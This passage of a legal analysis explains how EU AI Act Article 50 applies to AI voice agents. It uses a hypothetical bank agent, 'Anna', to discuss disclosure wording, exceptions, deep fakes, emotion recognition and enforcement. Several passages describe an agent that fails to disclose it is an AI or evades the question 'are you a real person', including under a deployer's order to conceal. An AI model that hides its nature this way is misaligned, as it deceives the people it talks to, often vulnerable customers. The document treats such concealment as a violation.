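For telephone calls, the European Commission expects an explicit spoken statement at the beginning, and gives the example "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone can support the statement, particularly for people with impaired sight, but can't replace it. A customer who hasn't learned what the tone means might take it for a fault on the line.

The word "assistant" isn't enough without "AI", since people also work as assistants. The Commission also rejects disclosures that appear only in terms and conditions, general notices that a company's services use AI, and statements that merely name the technology. A letter from a bank about its new AI caller wouldn't be enough either, even if the customer remembered it, because the guidelines call for disclosure in the conversation itself.

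The table applies this guidance to some possible opening lines.

| Opening line | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| A tone, then "This is Anna from your bank" | No: the tone can only support a spoken statement |
| "This is Anna, your digital assistant" | Probably not: a person could be a "digital assistant" |
| "Your bank uses AI to improve its services" | No: it doesn't say that this voice is an AI |
| "This call uses an LLM" | No: it names a technology without explaining that no human is speaking |
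| "I'm Google's automated booking service" | Unclear: it suggests a machine but doesn't mention AI |
| "I'm Anna, an AI system calling for your bank" | Yes, if Anna says it clearly |

Article 50(5) also governs when the disclosure must be made. The loan chatbot that disclosed only after the customer had decided would break it, and so would Anna if it froze the account before disclosing. One prominent disclosure before the first interaction is usually enough. If Anna calls again a week later, it should disclose again, because the Commission wants the information given at least once at the start of each session.

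The European Commission thinks that reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings. Its examples include conversations with elderly people and conversations where people are more easily misled, such as those about financial advice, insurance, health advice and complaints. Anna is talking to a 74-year-old about her money, although a fraud check isn't quite financial advice. A sensible place for a reminder would be just before the freeze: "I'm an AI, so tell me if you'd like a person to check this first." Article 50 doesn't require the offer of a person. The Commission also warns against giving so many notices that people stop noticing them, which might well happen if Anna said "I'm an AI" before every question.

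The provider must also make sure the agent discloses that it is an AI when someone asks what it is. Under the guidelines, which go further than Utah's on-request rule, the agent should also disclose this when the conversation suggests that the person is probably confused. This would help the many people in *REALITYTEST* who tried to find out without asking directly. If the customer says, "You sound young, dear, have you been at the bank long?", Anna should tell her that it is an AI. This duty is hard to meet because the software has to recognise a misunderstanding that nobody has stated.

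The Commission says that an AI agent acting for someone should also name that person or organisation, so that people know who authorised the agent and who is accountable for what it does. Anna would have to name the bank, which would help the customer if she had to complain later. But Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission has added a duty the legislators didn't write.

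Naming the bank also doesn't prove that the bank is calling. The Commission suggests that agents could disclose their identity in a verifiable form where feasible, for example through electronic certificates in the EU's digital identity wallets. That could work for an agent that sends an email, but Anna's customer hears only a voice and has no certificate to check.

### When the AI is obvious

The obviousness exception removes the duty if the AI would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The phrase comes from European consumer law, which uses it to describe the average consumer. The test is therefore whether a reasonably informed and careful customer would find it obvious that the voice is an AI, not whether a particular customer or an engineer would.

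The European Commission applies the test in two steps. The provider first works out who is likely to talk to the system, including people outside its target market. It then considers how informed and careful an average member of that audience would be, given how familiar those people are with AI. If the audience includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities, the provider has to expect less of the average member. The exception applies only if that person would have "almost no doubt" about what they were talking to.

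A human-sounding voice easily fails the test of whether it is obvious that the speaker is an AI. The Commission treats a realistic voice as a factor against obviousness, and any hesitations engineers have added to the speech would also count against the provider.

A robotic voice is more likely to qualify for the exception for obvious AI, but may still fail to. The Commission counts such a voice in favour of obviousness, and few borrowers are likely to have mistaken the Chinese debt collector for a person. But an artificial voice doesn't prove that an AI is choosing the words, since some people with speech disabilities use one to make calls. A cautious provider would therefore include a spoken disclosure even if the voice sounded robotic.

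The Commission says that a provider can't rely on the exception for obvious AI if the system is open to the general public and some users are vulnerable people to whom the AI is less obvious. Almost every bank has elderly customers, so on this reading Anna would have to disclose even with a robotic voice. The article's own wording is less strict, because it only requires the AI to be obvious to a reasonably careful person and doesn't mention the most vulnerable users. A court might therefore disagree with the Commission and decide that such a person would recognize a plainly mechanical voice as AI.

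The case for omitting disclosure is stronger for an internal helpdesk. If a bank trains its staff to use an AI voice line for forgotten passwords and they know it's an AI, the line needn't identify itself as one on every call. Truck drivers on a freight platform are also a specialised audience, but their expertise in trucking doesn't help them recognise a chatbot.

Like its American counterparts, this exception could grow as people get used to AI callers. The Commission tries to prevent this by saying that general awareness of AI doesn't mean people recognise it in a particular conversation, and that recognising it is getting harder. A bank therefore couldn't argue that everyone knows banks use AI. But if nearly every bank call came from an AI, the average customer might have "almost no doubt" that they were talking to one, and the exception would then apply.

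### Fighting crime

Anna's call is meant to prevent fraud, so the bank might try to use the exception for systems "authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences". The European Commission gives the example of an AI undercover agent. Police could use one to talk to suspected fraudsters, who would reveal very little if it disclosed that it was an AI.

The Commission extends the exception beyond the police to other public authorities. It doesn't mention private companies in that passage, but the wording of the article doesn't exclude them. The bank's bigger problem is finding a law that authorises what it did. Such a law must specify the purposes and circumstances in which the system may be used, and include safeguards for other people's rights. According to the Commission's guidelines, it must also explicitly authorise use without transparency. A general duty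 on banks to watch for suspicious payments is unlikely to meet that standard. The customer is also the likely victim, not a suspect, so there is no investigative reason to hide the AI from her.

Even an authorised system has to disclose that it is an AI if the public can use it to report crimes. The Commission's examples include police telephone hotlines and banks' fraud-reporting lines. The bank example matches the first variant of the case almost exactly, so when the customer phones the bank about a suspicious payment and Anna answers, Anna has to say that it is an AI. The AI that the police in Boulder use for non-emergency calls would have the same duty in Europe.

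The limit makes sense because a caller reporting a crime has to judge how much to say and whether anyone has understood. A witness who thinks a police officer has taken her statement may reasonably expect that officer to act on it.

### Research on undisclosed calls

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of researchers studying whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation. The researchers don't have to disclose that the voice is an AI, which would ruin the experiment, but research ethics and data protection law still apply.

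The exclusion applies only if research is the system's sole purpose. This is a problem for any study that randomises disclosure in a hospital's real follow-up calls, because the agent would also be used for patient care. Another exclusion covers testing before a product goes on the market, but it doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

Getting patients' agreement at discharge probably wouldn't satisfy Article 50 either, because they would know that an AI might call but wouldn't be told during a particular call that they were speaking to one. European researchers can still compare different disclosure wordings or use volunteers in simulated calls. A bank can't run an experiment that withholds disclosure from some of its own customers, even if it describes the experiment as research.

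### Synthetic audio, deep fakes and emotion recognition

Three other parts of Article 50 can apply to the same call. Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates audio must mark the output in a form that software can read and detect. The customer can't hear the mark, so it doesn't replace the spoken disclosure. The European Commission allows an exception for live audio that nobody records or stores, if marking isn't technically feasible and the listener knows the audio is artificial. A bank that records its calls would struggle to use this exception. Providers of systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, but got no extra time for the spoken disclosure.

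Article 50(4) may be more important because it puts a duty on the deployer. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake must disclose that the content is artificial. A deep fake is AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. If the bank gave Anna the cloned voice of a real employee, that voice would probably be a deep fake.

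Anna's voice might be a deep fake even if it copies nobody. The Commission reads "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and mentions realistic AI-generated personas and voices. On that reading, an invented woman from the fraud team counts if customers would take her for real, even if the bank didn't intend to deceive anyone. The bank has to consider elderly listeners who are more easily misled as well as the average listener. If the voice is a deep fake, the bank has its own duty to disclose, whoever built Anna.

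This reading fits the purpose of preventing deception, but it stretches the wording. If "existing persons" includes people who merely could exist, the word "existing" excludes little besides impossible beings. The bank could reasonably argue that an original synthetic voice resembles people in general rather than any particular existing person. Until a court decides, disclosure is the safer course, and it requires nothing more of the bank if Anna's opening line already includes it.

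Article 50(3) applies if the deployer uses the call to infer something about the customer from her biometric data, which can include her voice. A bank that uses software to detect fear in her voice would be using emotion recognition and would have to tell her. Software that guesses her age or sex from her voice may count as biometric categorisation, which the bank would also have to disclose. Saying "I'm an AI" wouldn't meet either duty, because a customer who knows she is talking to a machine may not know that it is assessing how frightened she sounds. Article 50 doesn't require the bank to explain why it does this, but data protection law may.

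### Whether the provider is the right target

The main objection to Article 50(1) is that it regulates the company that makes the agent, although the company that uses it has more control over the call. The bank decides whom its agent, Anna, phones, what the agent is called and what its instructions say. The bank could also instruct the agent never to admit being an AI, long after the provider had finished its work. The customer also knows her bank but has probably never heard of the provider.

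Recital 27, part of the Act's introductory text, describes transparency as meaning that AI systems are "developed and used" in a way that makes people aware of them (quoted in Barata Mir, 2025, *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*). Article 50(1) creates a duty only about how the systems are developed.

Starting with the provider is practical because one vendor may supply thousands of deployers, including dental practices and small shops whose owners have never read the AI Act. If the vendor builds in a good disclosure, all of them comply by default, and an authority can test one product instead of listening to thousands of companies' calls. The vendor can also make the disclosure hard to remove by having separate software play it as a fixed sentence before the language model says anything, so that no instruction to the model affects it.

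That solution works less well for questions later in the call. The vendor could add a filter that recognises "Are you a real person?" and triggers a fixed answer, but customers ask in many ways, and the filter might miss an indirect question such as how long Anna has worked there. Since an order to conceal usually overrides an instruction to disclose, the vendor may have to prevent deployers from giving that order, for instance by checking their instructions before an agent goes live.

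The vendor also knows less about the audience. The same product might serve a bank's elderly customers and a software company's engineers, and the two groups need different reminders. A vendor can offer settings for different kinds of call, but it relies on the bank to choose the right one. If the vendor can't tell who the audience is, it can make the agent disclose on every call, and the engineers will lose a few seconds.

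Article 50(1) doesn't clearly forbid a bank that is only a deployer from buying a compliant agent and finding a way to disable the disclosure. An authority could argue that the bank modified the system and became its provider, but the bank could reply that it only changed a setting. If the authority argued that the bank used an unlabelled deep fake, the bank could reply that it copied nobody's voice. The authority could also turn to consumer law, since the European Commission points out that the EU's ban on misleading commercial practices applies alongside the AI Act. The bank could reply that the customer wasn't deciding whether to buy anything.

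California's AB 1609 avoids this gap by putting the duty on the business that serves the customer. The two approaches are compatible. A European rule that barred deployers from disabling or contradicting a provider's disclosure would keep the advantages of building disclosure into the system, and would hold the bank responsible for actions only it controls.

### Enforcement and the first four months

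National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, do most of the enforcement. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, which helps when the customer never learns that Anna is an AI. Her grandson could complain for her, and so could a consumer group that tested the bank's line.

The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises some systems instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the office sole responsibility for a system when the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. Some systems are exempt from this rule, including some that financial institutions provide. If an AI company sold the bank a voice agent built on its own model, the AI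 Office would normally supervise that company, while a national authority supervised the bank. A national authority that suspected the vendor of a breach could ask the AI Office to act, and the office would have four months to say whether it would do so.

Dividing the work this way could slow cases in which the vendor and the bank blame each other. The authority that hears the complaint may have power over only one of them, and it may need the bank's instructions to Anna to find out which was at fault.

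The maximum fine for violating Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000. Authorities must consider how serious the violation was and whether it was negligent or intentional, so a vendor whose disclosure failed because of a bug should pay less than one that advertised a way to switch it off. Article 50 provides no compensation for the customer.

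The European Commission confirms that Article 50(1) had no grace period, but some governments weren't ready for it. On 6 August, four days after the duty began, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark hadn't yet named a national supervisor, so people there had no Danish authority to complain to. By early December, no fine or case under Article 50(1) appears to have become public. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so this isn't evidence that companies are complying.

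### Article 50 applied to Anna

In the original call, Anna's failure to disclose that it is an AI violates Article 50(1). This isn't obvious to the bank's customers, no law authorises the bank to conceal it, and Anna is doing real work. The provider is responsible. The bank is the provider if it built Anna or had it built under its own name. If a vendor supplied a finished product, the vendor is the provider, and the bank's own duty depends mainly on whether Anna's voice is a deep fake.

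| Call | What Article 50 requires under the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|
| Anna calls and the customer doesn't ask | Anna discloses that it is an AI and names the bank before asking about the payment. It probably reminds her before the freeze |
| The customer phones and Anna answers | Anna discloses as soon as it answers. The crime exception doesn't cover a line for reporting fraud |
| A hospital's agent calls a patient | The agent discloses at the start and probably again before any health advice, even if a nurse reads the answers later |
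| The customer asks and Anna evades | Anna has to say that it is an AI, even if it already did so at the start |

The last row matters for customers who miss the opening line. Suppose Anna says "I'm an AI system" while the customer is turning down the television, and five minutes later the customer asks whether she is talking to a real person. The bank can't rely on the opening disclosure. If Anna answers that it is calling from the fraud team, the provider has failed in its duty even though the answer is true.
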